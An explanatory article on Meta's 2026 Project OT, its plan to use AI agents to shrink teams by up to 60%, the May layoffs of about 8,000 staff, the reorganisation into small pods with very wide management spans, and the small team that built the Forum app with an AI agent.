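# Meta's abandoned 2026 plan to replace staff with AI agents (Project OT)

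## What Reuters reported and what Meta confirmed

Project OT, short for Organization Transformation, was Meta's 2026 plan to hand much of its employees' daily work to AI and keep smaller teams to supervise it. Executives scheduled two rounds of restructuring, for May and November. On the night of 19 May, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg stopped planning for the second round. The next day Meta carried out the first, laying off about 8,000 people, roughly 10% of its staff. The scale of the plan and Zuckerberg's decision became public only on 26 August, when Reuters published an investigation.

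### Background

Meta also owns WhatsApp and earns most of its money from advertising. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, puts its annual revenue at $228 billion and its profit at $68 billion, so financial distress does not explain the plan. But in a Reuters report of 2 July 2026, Paul and Rozen gave a projection of up to $145 billion in spending on AI infrastructure that year, and described the restructuring as partly a way to pay for it.

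At the end of 2025 Meta employed about 78,000 people. Arise News' *Meta’s AI Workforce Revolution Falters As Zuckerberg Scraps Second Layoff Wave* reports that the company eliminated around 25% of its workforce between late 2022 and early 2023. It then hired again, and by 2025 headcount had returned to its 2022 level, as Gergely notes. One of Meta's human-resources executives used the earlier cuts as the point of comparison for Project OT.

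Meta had 75,472 employees at the end of June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60% and replace the work*, which takes the number from another outlet's reading of Meta's quarterly filing. That total included about 8,000 people who were leaving under the May cut, and without them it was closer to 67,500.

An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to carry out a task of many steps by itself, instead of only answering questions. For example, a programmer describes a change to Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, and it reads the existing code, edits it and runs the tests. Paul and Rozen reported that Zuckerberg later told staff Meta's executives had been "super optimistic" about such tools when they began planning the restructuring.

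AI models learn from examples called training data, and an agent can learn to operate a computer from recordings of people doing so. In 2026 Meta began recording how its US employees used computers, under a programme called the Model Capability Initiative (MCI). It also moved engineers into a new unit, Applied AI Engineering, where many of them wrote programming problems for models to practise on.

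"AI native" is Meta's term for an organisation designed from the start around AI tools and agents. Arise News quotes a description of the idea from one Project OT document: "AI-ready tools and agents interact, workflows are automated, new builds are AI-first."

### Timeline, January to August 2026

Most of these dates come from Paul and Rozen and from *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*, a summary of the Reuters investigation by the Cypriot newspaper Politis.

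- January: Zuckerberg and his senior executives draw up Project OT at a retreat at his compound in Hawaii.
- Early March: Meta creates a new AI engineering organisation, as reported by Jungco (2026), in *Meta Builds New AI ‘Data Engine’ Teams to Train Smarter Models*.
- March: Reuters reports that Meta is planning layoffs that could reach 20% of staff or more.
- April: Reuters reports that Meta will cut 10% on 20 May and make further cuts later in the year.
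- April: Meta installs the MCI recording software on US employees' computers.
- 19 May: Zuckerberg stops planning for the second round, hours before the first.
- 20 May: Meta lays off about 8,000 people; in the same week it moves about 7,000 others into AI work.
- June: Meta pauses MCI while it investigates an exposure of sensitive data.
- 2 July: Zuckerberg tells a staff meeting that agents have progressed more slowly than he expected.
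- 26 August: Reuters publishes its investigation of Project OT.

### The Reuters investigation

Katie Paul reported the investigation for Reuters in *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026). She drew on scores of internal documents, posts and recordings, and on conversations with more than 20 people with inside knowledge of the company, according to the extract in Slashdot's *How Meta's Plan To Replace Workers With AI Agents Fell Apart* (2026). Naomi Gleit, Meta's head of product, spoke to Reuters on the record in June about the working practices of Meta's Singapore office, but the sources for the central claims about the plan are anonymous.

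Reuters was careful to attach a basis to each of those claims, and the basis varies a good deal.

| Claim | Basis given by Reuters |
|---|---|
| AI would take over much daily work, with smaller groups of staff overseeing it | One internal planning document and three people familiar with the project |
| Many teams might shrink by as much as 60% | Two of those three people, describing scenario-planning exercises |
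| Job losses would match or exceed the earlier cuts of around 25% | A human-resources executive's projection, in another internal document |
| The restructuring would come in two rounds, May and November | Internal planning documents |
| Meta called off planning for November | One internal document |

The best-known number in the story, 60%, originally came from two unnamed people. Politis attributes it to planning documents, which makes it look firmer than it does in Reuters' own wording. Meta later confirmed the figure for some teams, so the weak sourcing matters less. The projection of 25% or more has no such confirmation. It was one executive's estimate, and nothing in the article indicates that Zuckerberg or anyone else approved it as a target.

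Paul's earlier reporting on the same restructuring is some reason to trust the August article. The April report gave the correct size and date of the first round about a month ahead. *Exclusive-Meta lays out details of May 20 restructuring in internal document* (Paul, 2026), published on the eve of the layoffs, was again based on internal material, and the July account of Zuckerberg's remarks to staff was based on a recording that Reuters had heard. The March report of possible cuts of 20% or more looked too high when Meta laid off 10% in May. It looks more plausible now that Meta is known to have been preparing a second round, but the figure can't be checked because that round never took place.

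Dozens of other outlets carried the story, but nearly all of them were retelling Paul's article, so their agreement adds nothing to the evidence Reuters gathered. TechSpot, for instance, recounts that Zuckerberg met senior executives hours before the layoffs and halted the planning for November at that meeting. The detail is useful, but it comes from the same Reuters investigation and doesn't independently confirm the meeting. The only substantial check on the article from outside Reuters is Meta's reply to it.

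### Meta's response

Meta acknowledged that Project OT existed and described it as a year-long effort to cut costs, redesign team structures and move staff into priority areas such as producing training data, The Next Web reported. It confirmed that it had planned two rounds of job cuts and that the most drastic scenarios would have cut some teams by up to 60%. Meta added that leaders cancelled the second round before working out how many people would lose their jobs.

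Because of that last point, any figure for the jobs "saved" in November is a guess. Gergely suspects that Meta had in mind a cut of 30 to 40% across the company, but Reuters cited no document or person giving a total in that range.

Meta disputed the scale of the plan Reuters described and how firm it was. It said that it never intended to cut 60% of the whole company, that several major units were not part of the exercise, and that the scenarios always allowed for moving people to other work instead of laying them off. In a statement quoted by Outlook Business, Meta said it had asked some teams to study "the potential impact of redeployments, open role closures and cuts". It said it did not go ahead with every scenario, "and it was never assumed we would".

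Reuters and Meta largely agree on the 60% figure. Reuters also attributed it to scenario-planning exercises and applied it to teams, never to the whole company. The confusion arose in later coverage. The A.V. Club's *Mark Zuckerberg confesses Meta’s mighty AI takeover is not going well* wrongly reported that Zuckerberg had admitted the failure of a plan to remove 60 percent of the company's workforce. His July remarks concerned the slow progress of agents and the timing of the reorganisation. Meta confirmed the 60% scenarios for certain teams in its August reply to Reuters.

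The word "scenario" fits the project as a whole less well. Outlook Business reports that Meta called Project OT a scenario-planning exercise, but in its quoted statement the company describes only an exercise it asked of some teams "as part of our company restructuring". Meta carried out the first round of that restructuring in May, as its planners had scheduled, and transferred thousands of people. By June at least 11 units had also adopted pods, the teams of about three to five people that the plan favoured. Meta can fairly say that it had not decided on a 60% cut anywhere, but it had certainly decided to reorganise around AI and had begun to do so.

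Meta declined to say which units the 60% scenarios covered, so outsiders cannot tell whether these were large engineering groups or small support teams, which makes the figure hard to interpret. It also declined to comment on the internal data about what its agents had achieved and what damage they had done. Those numbers rest on posts that Reuters saw, including one by the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth. Internal material mentioned unspecified "AI systems" that would help unit heads oversee 30 to 50 people each. According to The Next Web, Meta would not explain the phrase but insisted that people, not AI, decided performance ratings and promotions. Meta did not make Zuckerberg available for an interview.

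Even so, Meta disclosed far more in its August reply than it had in the spring. In March it had dismissed the first report of large layoffs as "speculative", without saying that the report was false. Given what Meta has since confirmed, that response was at best evasive. Executives then said nothing to the staff about the layoff plans for more than a month, Paul reported, and employees began answering their posts on the internal network with pictures of elephants, for the elephant in the room. Senior managers were told in a talking-points document from the same period to prepare people for roles that would "evolve" because of AI, according to Politis.

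### The reason nobody has established

Reuters said it could not determine what prompted Zuckerberg's reversal, as Politis notes near the end of its summary. Many readers still came away from the August coverage thinking that the trouble with the restructuring was that the AI "wasn't good enough", an explanation put most bluntly in the subheading of Engadget's *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan that would have laid off thousands*.

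Reuters reported that by the night of 19 May, employees were in open revolt, internal data suggested that agents were not delivering the productivity gains Meta had hoped for, and some investors were asking what the spending on AI had bought. The article introduces these pressures with the words "by then", which establishes that they existed when Zuckerberg decided, but not which of them influenced him or whether something else did.

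Some outlets that retold the story presented this sequence of events as cause and effect. Slashdot's introduction to its extract said that the revolt and the disappointing gains led Zuckerberg to scrap the second round. The Next Web wrote in its first sentence that Meta gave up the most aggressive part of the plan "when the technology did not deliver", but said some paragraphs later that Reuters could not establish what changed his mind. Engadget's subheading also gives a cause, while the body of the article says that Reuters did not uncover the reasons and that the weak results of the AI push "may have been" one of them. Poor performance by the agents is a plausible explanation for the decision, but so far it is an inference.

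The word "abandoned" may also overstate what happened. Zuckerberg halted the planning for November, and after the layoffs he wrote to the remaining staff that he did "not expect other company-wide layoffs this year". Engadget points out that this wording does not rule out smaller cuts in 2026 or large ones in 2027. Parts of Meta still work in the small AI-assisted teams that the plan called for. Reuters could not find out what further restructuring the company now intends.

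## The plan to shrink teams by up to 60%

### Origins in 2025

Meta's executives began studying AI native companies in 2025, before they planned to turn Meta into one. Alex Schultz, the chief data officer, and Naomi Gleit, the head of product, visited Asia that year and admired how startups there had built their organisation charts around AI. Three people familiar with the trips described them to Reuters, in a passage that Gergely quotes. Executives also commissioned research into how AI startups were structured and set up pilot projects to work out what being AI native would mean at Meta. A single person described the research, while internal documents describe the pilots.

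Gleit told Reuters in June 2026 that she had spent "quite a bit of time" in Meta's Singapore office. Its practices had "inspired some of the teams in California and New York", she said, and many of the ideas were bottom-up, according to The Next Web. These remarks support the account of working practices but don't mention job cuts. The News International's *Meta's secret plan to cut 60% of some teams with AI* (2026) exaggerates them by saying that Schultz and Gleit spent considerable time observing Asian startups, when Gleit was talking about time in one of Meta's own offices.

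The plan to reduce headcount came from Meta's top executives, even if individual teams had adopted some practices on their own. At the January retreat in Hawaii, Zuckerberg and his senior executives planned to extend a way of working used by startups, which Meta had tried in pilots, across much of the 78,000-person company. They planned to make the first cuts about four months later.

In March, Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, took over the AI native effort, known internally as "AI For Work", from another executive, Guy Rosen. His memo to employees, quoted in *Meta appoints a new leader responsible for leading the company's transition* (2026), praised the early pilots and how quickly staff had adopted AI tools.

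### What executives expected of smaller teams

One planning document described the smaller teams that would supervise the agents as "talent-dense", management jargon for a team where almost everyone is unusually good at the job. According to *Mark Zuckerberg tenía un ambicioso plan para reemplazar al personal de Meta* (Ortiz, 2026), the 60% scenarios assumed that one highly capable person with AI could take on tasks that had previously needed a larger group.

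If a team loses 60% of its members and has to deliver as much as before, each remaining person must account for 2.5 times as much work, including whatever the agents do. After a 25% cut, each must account for 1.33 times as much, and after a 10% cut, 1.11 times. Meta could have reduced the work by dropping some projects, but Gergely understands the plan as a bet that the smaller teams would operate as well as the old ones.

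He also connects the 60% with pods, the teams of three to five people that were to replace teams of 10 to 20, citing an internal presentation that Reuters obtained. The figure fits small teams, since a team of 10 that becomes a pod of four shrinks by 60%. But a team of 20 that becomes a single pod of five shrinks by 75%, more than in the most drastic scenario Meta has confirmed. If 60% was the limit, the larger teams would have had to keep enough people for two pods.

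### Four ways to shrink a team

Executives could shrink a team by laying people off, transferring them to other units, closing vacancies, or pushing out people whom Meta considered poor performers. The mix matters a lot for employees, because a transfer leaves Meta's total headcount unchanged and closing a vacancy removes a post without anyone losing a job.

The head of a hypothetical team with 20 posts, two of them vacant, could cut it to eight by closing both vacancies, transferring four people, laying off five and pushing out one as a poor performer. The team would shrink by 60%, and six of its 18 employees would leave the company.

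Reuters reported in *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* that Meta would offer some employees roles in new units. TechSpot omits these transfers and lists layoffs, hiring freezes and performance-related exits as ways to reach 60%, so its readers could easily mistake the whole reduction for job losses.

Meta had already cut about 3,600 people in February 2025, citing poor performance, and Fortune (2025) reported that some of them disputed the label. Kaila Curry, a content manager, wrote that her mid-year review had rated her as exceeding expectations and that Meta had never put her on an improvement plan. Another former employee called the company's description of the people it was cutting "flat-out wrong". Both had just lost their jobs, and outsiders can't check their accounts against Meta's records. But if managers have a target for cuts, they have a reason to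 rate more people as poor performers, and such exits may not appear in the company's layoff totals.

### "Irreplaceable Talent" and pay for AI engineers

Meta also created a human-resources tool to identify "Irreplaceable Talent", including a hypothetical type of employee called the "10X Performer", according to TechSpot. In the software industry, a "10x" engineer supposedly produces ten times as much as an average colleague. The tool fits a plan for deep cuts, since managers need to know early whom they must keep. It is weaker evidence of the size of those cuts, because a company might want the same list to decide on retention bonuses.

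People familiar with the planning said Meta intended to spend some of the savings from job cuts on large pay packages for top AI engineers. Meta was reportedly offering such packages well before Project OT. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* recounts that Wired reported deals in 2025 worth as much as $300 million over four years for AI executives, though Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the reports were false. ThePrint's *Inside Meta’s new workplace hierarchy. AI elite vs everyone else*, which summarises a July 2026 Bloomberg column, put some packages above $200 million. *Meta内部“K型分裂”加剧*, by 杨, says Meta has also offered some people up to $500,000 in extra equity to stay.

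If the Wired figure is right, one such package costs $75 million a year. Assuming an average Meta employee costs the company $400,000 a year, a round number chosen only for illustration, that is as much as about 190 average employees. A few dozen hires at that level could use up most of the savings from a cut the size of May's.

### What 60%, 25% and 10% mean in people

Press accounts of Project OT often confuse three figures: the scenarios for cutting some teams by 60%, a human-resources executive's projection of cuts of around 25% or more across the whole company, and the 10% of staff that Meta actually laid off. The headline of InternetUA's *Цукерберг хотів скоротити 60% працівників Meta і замінити їх ШІ* (2026) says Zuckerberg wanted to cut 60% of Meta's workers, but the article applies the figure only to some teams.

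The table converts the company-wide percentages into numbers of employees, based on the 78,000 Meta had at the end of 2025. It also includes the possible layoffs of 20% or more that Reuters reported in March, and Gergely's guess of 30 to 40%.

| Share of all staff | Where the figure comes from | People | Remainder after the 8,000 laid off in May |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | First round, carried out | 7,800 (about 8,000 in practice) | None |
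| 20% or more | Reuters' report in March | 15,600 or more | 7,600 or more |
| Around 25% or more | One executive's projection | 19,500 or more | 11,500 or more |
| 30–40% | Gergely's guess | 23,400–31,200 | 15,400–23,200 |
| 60% | Misreading of the team scenarios | 46,800 | 38,800 |

The figures in the last column come from subtraction and are not planned sizes for the second round, which Meta says it never worked out. The subtraction also assumes that everyone in the total would have left in one of the two rounds, although some might have left separately as poor performers.

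The executive's projection of cuts "as big as or bigger" than the earlier ones sets a minimum but no maximum, and the comparison could refer to the number of people or to their share of the workforce. Gergely summarizes this as Meta's HR projecting a bigger layoff than in 2022 and 2023, which is firmer than what Reuters reported.

The table can't show the 60% figure correctly, as a cut to particular teams, because Meta won't name them. If those teams made up 5% of the staff, cutting each by 60% would have removed 2,340 jobs, or 3% of the company. If they made up 25%, it would have removed 11,700 jobs, or 15%. To shrink the whole company by 25% through 60% cuts alone, Meta would have had to cut teams totaling about 32,500 people, 42% of its workforce, without transferring anyone. Smaller cuts across more teams could also have reached 25%.

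The same calculation can be used to check Gergely's guess of a 30 to 40% company-wide cut. If every affected team lost 60% of its people through layoffs, those teams would have to contain half of Meta's staff for a 30% cut, and two-thirds for a 40% cut. Meta says several major units were outside the exercise. A 30% cut would still be possible without them, but 40% looks difficult unless those units were fairly small or Meta planned to cut them separately.

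TechSpot reports that by the end of May, layoffs and transfers had together reduced some engineering units by as much as 30%, half the cut in the most drastic scenario. For a unit that had shrunk from 100 people to 70, losing another 30 in November would have been harder than the first cut because it would have removed 43% of the remaining staff.

### How much was only a scenario

Meta's description of the 60% cuts as scenarios is credible, since planners normally include an extreme case to see what it would involve. TechSpot wrote that internal planning "called for" such cuts, which is a stronger claim than in the Reuters text that Slashdot reproduces, where executives only "explored" them.

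The May transfers also support Meta's point, which Politis notes, that redeployment was always an option. In its August statement, Meta said the exercise "ultimately resulted in moving thousands of employees to do priority work". This is accurate but leaves out the slightly larger number of people who lost their jobs in the first round.

Meta had already scheduled the second round for November when Zuckerberg intervened, but nobody had settled its size.

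The human-resources executive's projection of the total cuts seems at odds with Meta's claim that it had not worked out a number. Once Meta fixed the first round at 10%, the projection implied that most of the cuts were still to come. Both accounts can be true if the projection was an early forecast and Meta means that it had no approved list or target for November. Even then, executives would have known from the forecast roughly what they were preparing for, and Meta's reply makes the second round sound more open than that.

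### Why Meta wanted smaller teams

Meta acknowledged that cost-cutting was one of its aims, but job cuts could not have paid for much of its AI infrastructure. At the illustrative cost of $400,000 per employee, cutting 19,500 people would save $7.8 billion a year. That is about 11% of Meta's annual profit, but only about 5% of the $145 billion that Meta might spend on AI infrastructure in 2026. Severance pay, which departing staff usually receive, would also delay the savings.

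Meta also needed people for its AI projects. Producing training data takes a lot of skilled labour, and shrinking product teams was a quick way to find engineers for it without hiring. The 7,000 transfers in May make this one of the better-supported motives. It also explains why Meta could want smaller teams even where agents could not yet take over the work.

Gergely proposes a more personal motive. He finds the hurry puzzling in a company with record revenue and profits, and his "hunch" is that Zuckerberg fears a startup will do to Meta what Facebook did to Myspace. Myspace was the leading social network until Facebook overtook it in April 2008. Myspace then had about 800 employees, twice as many as Facebook, but over the next three years it lost more than 40 million monthly visitors and most of its staff. Gergely thinks Facebook won because it was more nimble and focused. He suggests that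 Anthropic, which has about one-twentieth of Meta's workforce, could be a modern equivalent. Anthropic doesn't run a social network, but chatting with an AI model competes with Instagram for people's time.

Gergely himself objects that Myspace was a young company when it collapsed, only six months older than Facebook, while Meta is among the ten most valuable listed companies in the world. He also offers no testimony from anyone close to Zuckerberg. Some evidence supports the broader idea that Meta was worried about small competitors. *Meta appoints a new leader responsible for leading the company's transition* presents Bosworth's appointment in March as part of an effort to become more agile and keep an edge over AI-native startups with fewer staff. In an essay quoted by The Next Web, Zuckerberg has since written that "company sizes may shrink" as AI develops. Neither source shows that fear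 of a particular rival drove the decisions in January.

The trips to Asia and the commissioned research are better evidence of admiration for startups than of fear of them. But startups were a poor guide to how quickly Meta could change. Gergely points out that AI native companies have small teams because they have grown slowly, without mass layoffs, whereas Meta meant to reach a similar team size within a year by cutting existing teams. A Meta unit cut from 100 people to 40 would still have the systems that 100 people had built but would have lost many of those who understood them, while a startup that has only ever employed 40 people has built its products and habits around that number.

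## The trial of small teams of "builders"

### Ime Archibong's pilot

Meta began testing small teams before its executives made plans to shrink the large ones. In 2025 Ime Archibong, a vice president of product management, started a pilot with five pods, each with two or three engineers and a designer. Product teams at Meta traditionally planned in six-month cycles. Archibong's pods had AI tools and worked in four-week sprints to build prototypes, according to TechSpot.

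The pilot needed only 15 to 20 people. If each pod finished one prototype per sprint, the five pods would produce about 30 in six months. In the post announcing the pilot, Archibong compared the method to basketball, where "embracing the fast break lets you take more shots – and better ones". He expected AI tools to let teams explore more ideas at lower cost. This makes sense for new products, because a company that can build a prototype in a month can try several ideas and discard most of them, instead of deciding on paper which one deserves half a year of work. Arise News also quotes his belief that this was "the winning strategy" for an "AI-first era", but this was a forecast he made when the pilot launched.

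The pilot could show whether three or four people with AI tools can get from an idea to a working prototype in a month, but not whether they can run a mature product. A prototype only has to demonstrate how a feature would work, while the team behind an established part of Instagram has to keep it running for a huge number of users, fix security holes, and change old code without breaking what other teams have built on it.

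Archibong also changed the team's size, tools and planning period at the same time. If the pods did well, the AI tools or the shorter deadline might have been the reason, and a team of 12 might have gained as much from both. To separate these effects, Meta would have needed some larger teams with the same tools and deadlines.

### The AI-Native Playbook

By October 2025, three months before the retreat in Hawaii, Meta had an internal "AI-Native Playbook" that urged other product teams to replace groups of 10 to 20 specialists with pods of three to five people. Engineers, designers and product managers would all be called "builders". Meta would cut layers of middle management, and each unit head would oversee 30 to 50 people.

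The table gives the reduction if a single pod takes over from a whole team.

| Size of the old team | Pod of 3 | Pod of 4 | Pod of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70% | 60% | 50% |
| 15 | 80% | 73% | 67% |
| 20 | 85% | 80% | 75% |

The reduction ranges from 50% to 85%, and in seven of the nine combinations it exceeds the 60% in Meta's most drastic scenarios. The playbook was closer to a rough outline than a staffing plan, unless the bigger teams were to keep more than one pod.

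The single job title was meant to change how people worked. In a conventional team, a product manager decides what to build, a designer decides how it should look and an engineer writes the code, so even a small change may have to wait for three people. A builder with AI tools could do all three jobs. But builders must judge work outside their own training, with fewer specialists nearby to notice mistakes.

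The playbook also called for "agent-assisted analysis" in choosing each day's priorities. The Next Web wrote that this analysis would set the priorities, but TechSpot wrote only that AI would assist in setting them, which is closer to the playbook's wording. For example, an agent might sort the overnight bug reports and suggest which one a pod should fix first. Assigning work is a large part of a middle manager's job, so Meta needed another way to do it if it was going to remove that layer of management.

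### Pods without job cuts

Meta tried the structure on a larger scale in early 2026 in Reality Labs, the division that makes its headsets and smart glasses. Around 1,000 people working on developer tools received the titles "AI Builder", "AI Pod Lead" or "AI Org Lead". The Decoder's *Meta tests new way of working with "AI-native pods" to boost productivity*, which draws on Business Insider's account of an internal memo, reports that engineers might take on design tasks and that Meta wanted a big improvement in productivity and product quality.

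The reorganisation left total headcount unchanged, and Meta said it was unrelated to the company's recent layoffs, according to AllMind AI's *Meta is rebranding employee titles and roles*, a summary of press coverage. A thousand people can form 200 to 333 pods of three to five. If they had started in teams of 10 to 20 and Meta had kept only one pod per team, 150 to 500 would have remained. Pods therefore don't require layoffs. The number of jobs depends on how many pods replace each old team, and the Reality Labs trial couldn't show whether one was enough.

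By June 2026, at least 11 units had pods, including engineering and research teams. Units differ in size, so it is hard to tell from this count how many people worked this way. Janelle Gale, Meta's head of people, gave the official reason for the pods in a memo two days before the May layoffs. She wrote that many parts of the company could now use "smaller teams of pods/cohorts that can move faster and with more ownership", as quoted in the Miami Herald's *Meta begins 8,000 global job cuts in AI efficiency push*. She also expected the work to be more rewarding.

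### Pod leads without authority

One internal announcement called the new management system a "village approach". The unit head would formally manage everyone in the unit, with support from human-resources staff, and pod leads would run the daily work. With three to five people per pod, a unit head would have to keep track of between six and about 16 pods.

One employee Meta had put in charge of a pod complained internally about having no manager training and "not getting access to ratings & manager tools". This is a single complaint, but pod leads were not meant to handle ratings. In Reality Labs, too, they managed the daily work while org leads handled reviews and promotions. The missing training looks more like an oversight, since someone who directs four people's work every day needs much the same skills as a manager.

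Under this arrangement, a pod lead sees what each builder does but can't reward good work or deal formally with bad work. The unit head can do both, but must judge up to 50 people and rarely works with most of them. If a builder ignores the pod lead, the lead has to persuade the unit head to step in. Meta could have eased the problem by giving pod leads a formal say in ratings, but that would effectively have made them managers, the layer the playbook was supposed to remove.

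### From 50 people per manager to 20

Meta had cut management roles before. *Meta is 'flattening' its workforce* (Frier and Wagner, 2023) reported that the company was asking many managers and directors to leave or become individual contributors, the industry's term for employees who manage nobody. Meta's staff called this "flattening".

The most extreme case was Applied AI Engineering, a new unit that produced training data. In March 2026 its head, Maher Saba, announced one manager for every 50 individual contributors in a memo seen by The Wall Street Journal, according to LeadDev's *Meta’s new AI unit takes flat management structures to the extreme* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put the unit at around 2,000 people in May, which would mean about 40 managers. Some teams at Meta had previously had about one manager for every eight people, according to IBTimes UK's *Managers Who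 Survived Meta's Massive AI Layoff Forced to Switch*. At that ratio, the unit would have needed about 250 managers. Meta turned some of its engineering managers back into individual contributors.

Fifty engineers per manager is far outside normal practice. *Meta's new AI team has 50 engineers per boss* (Zillman, 2026) gives 25 as the usual upper limit and cites a Gallup survey in which the average American manager had 12.1 people in 2025, up from 10.9 a year earlier. André Spicer, a professor of organisational behaviour and dean of Bayes Business School in London, told Zillman that the right number, according to research, is seven, give or take a few, and predicted that Meta's experiment would "end in tragedy".

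Zuckerberg managed more people than most executives do. Fortune (2025) reported in May that he led a "small group" of 25 to 30 people that met in full twice a week. He may have concluded that large groups work well. But people at that level usually run their own organisations and need little day-to-day direction, whereas many engineers in Applied AI Engineering had just moved to an unfamiliar job.

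A simple calculation shows how quickly the load grows. Suppose a manager spends half an hour a week talking to each person.

| Case | People per manager | Hours a week in individual talks |
|---|---|---|
| Spicer's figure from research | About 7 | 3.5 |
| Some Meta teams before the change | About 8 | 4 |
| US average in 2025 | 12.1 | 6 |
| Usual outer limit | 25 | 12.5 |
| Unit heads in the playbook | 30–50 | 15–25 |
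| Applied AI Engineering in March 2026 | 50 | 25 |

A manager with 50 people would spend more than half of a 40-hour week on these conversations alone, so in practice they would cut them short or talk only to some people. Spicer expects "the loudest people or the problem cases" to take up most of the attention, while managers burn out and junior staff get too little help. He accepts that flat structures suit software engineers better than most workers, because engineers coordinate with one another and share professional standards. He also thinks AI could take over some of the task allocation and counselling that middle managers do.

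Meta soon retreated from the ratio. Tech Brew's *Meta’s move-fast-and-break-morale era* lists a cap of about 20 people per manager among the measures the company proposed to restore morale, alongside better office kitchens and bigger travel budgets. That is still well above the American average, but Meta had to find more managers, because a unit of 2,000 people needs 100 at that ratio instead of 40.

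In September 2026 Meta began asking some individual contributors in the same unit whether they would like to manage people again. Business Insider first reported this, citing four people familiar with the matter. *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta bet that AI would shrink its management ranks* (Tronco, 2026), in Fortune, and *Meta Asks Some AI Employees To Become Managers Again In New Reorganization* (2026), from the news agency dpa-AFX, repeat that report, so all three rest on the same four sources. The moves were reportedly voluntary. Tronco's headline describes Meta as "quietly rebuilding" its management ranks, but offers to an unknown number of people in one division are weak evidence for that.

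Even so, the offers are a change of direction. The May layoffs fell disproportionately on managers, as Tronco notes, and within four months Meta was looking for managers again. The lower cap explains this demand at least as well as a wider loss of confidence in small teams does, since a company can keep its pods and still decide that 50 people are too many for one manager.

Other companies have reversed similar changes. In 2015 the online shoe retailer Zappos introduced "holacracy", a system with no managers or job titles, and offered to pay employees to leave if they weren't fully committed to it. The company later brought managers back to refocus staff on customers. Meta never went that far, and Zappos wasn't counting on AI to do the managers' work. Office computers may be a more relevant precedent. Spicer says they led companies to remove many middle managers in the 1980s and 1990s. The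 managers returned in larger numbers as companies grew more complex.

### The case for small teams

The number of people who report to one manager is separate from the number who work together on a product. Gergely criticizes Meta's plan but accepts that a smaller team can spend less time communicating and decide faster. The effect can be large because the number of pairs who might talk to each other grows much faster than the team. A team of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so a team of 15 has 105 and a pod of four has six.

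Meta can get some of this benefit without cutting anyone. Dividing 15 people into three pods of five leaves 30 pairs within the pods and three among the pod leads. That only helps if the pods can work independently. When two pods have to change the same code, their members must talk to each other, and a big, old product like Facebook has a lot of shared code.

Gergely thinks a tiny team works best when its members are very senior, have good judgement, know the product extremely well and no longer care about growing professionally. A company could assemble some teams like that, but probably not hundreds. He also mentions a remote-only HR software startup with 70 engineers that assigns one engineer to each project and says this works well. The startup is judging its own method, and its systems are presumably much smaller than Meta's.

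### Holidays, faults and lost knowledge

The most concrete objection is that a pod is too small to run a healthy on-call rota by itself. Engineers on a rota take turns to be available at any hour in case something breaks, and Gergely says a healthy one needs at least six engineers. If each turn lasts a week, six engineers are each on call for between eight and nine weeks a year. With three engineers, that rises to more than 17 weeks, and with two, to half the year. The pods in Archibong's pilot had two or three engineers, and even the largest pod in the playbook has only five members, some of whom may have been designers until recently.

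Pods could share an on-call rota, but the engineer on call might have to repair a feature that another pod had built, and would probably need longer to find the fault. By June, Meta's own figures also showed more major incidents than a year earlier, so on-call duty was becoming more demanding as teams got smaller.

Absences cause a similar problem on ordinary days. Gergely imagines one person on holiday, another off sick and a third at an appointment that can't be moved. A team of 15 would barely notice, but a pod of five would have two people left and a pod of three would have none.

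He also spoke to Meta teams that had lost important engineers to training-data work, including some knowledge that nobody else had. Some teams shrank by 30 to 40% and struggled with their workload. This is some of the best available evidence on what happened when Meta reduced existing teams, although Gergely doesn't give the number of teams, and people in trouble may be more willing to talk to a journalist. It is also better evidence about sudden cuts than about small teams in general. If Meta had given departing engineers several months to hand over their work, the remaining staff could have kept more of the knowledge.

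Two other problems would take longer to appear. Engineers in a large team learn by reviewing one another's work, and Gergely doubts that someone who works mostly with AI will develop equally good judgement. He also argues that people in larger teams have spare time to try out ideas, in which case small teams could hinder Archibong's aim of exploring more ideas. A pod that only builds prototypes has time for new ideas by design, but once it also has to maintain a product, maintenance will often come first.

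### Forum, an app built by a small team

Meta stuck with small teams after it stopped planning the second round. *How Meta Built Forum With AI-Native Engineering* (Guo, Luo et al., October 2026) describes how a small team of Meta engineers built Forum, a separate app for Facebook groups, from scratch with an AI agent. This is stronger evidence for small teams than the 2025 pilot because the team released a finished product.

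The engineers wanted the agent to plan, write, test and correct a change, while a person set the goal, watched for problems and approved the result. Some stages already ran this way, but in others an engineer still took part in every attempt. The team found that agents needed very precise instructions, because they failed on ambiguities that an engineer would have resolved by intuition.

Checking the agent's work was the hard part. If automatic checks are weak, engineers save time writing code but lose it reviewing code that only looks finished. The team therefore required each change to pass automated tests and visual checks before it counted as complete. Other agents operated the app as a user would and reported anything that had stopped working. An engineer still had to approve every change Meta released.

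If such checks are reliable, they answer part of the case against pods, because a few engineers can supervise more work than they could write. Agents also help the Forum team trace faults after launch, which could make on-call duty easier for a small group. Guo and colleagues were open about what remained unfinished, but they were describing their own project on their employer's blog. They could also design Forum's code for agents from the beginning, whereas a pod that takes over an old product inherits code written for people, often with few tests and with some of it understood only by colleagues who have left.

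## The May 2026 layoffs and the transfer of 7,000 staff

### How employees learned of the cuts

In March, Reuters reported that Meta might cut 20% or more of its staff. Meta called the report "speculative". Most employees did not find out whether they would keep their jobs until 20 May.

Janelle Gale, Meta's head of people, confirmed in a memo on 23 April that Meta would lay off about 10% of its staff on 20 May and close about 6,000 open roles. OPB's *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff* (2026) reports that Bloomberg published the memo and that a Meta spokesperson confirmed it to NPR. In the text printed by Business Today (2026), Gale wrote that Meta was announcing the layoffs with fewer details settled than usual because the news had leaked. For almost four weeks, employees did not know who would be laid off.

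Gale also wrote that Meta had been working on the changes "over the last few weeks". Executives had drawn up Project OT in January, so this can only describe the detailed preparations.

Meta also closed 6,000 vacancies, so the cut was deeper than 10% for teams that were expecting new colleagues. With those posts filled, Meta would have had about 84,000 employees. After the layoffs, it was on course to have about 70,000, or 17% fewer.

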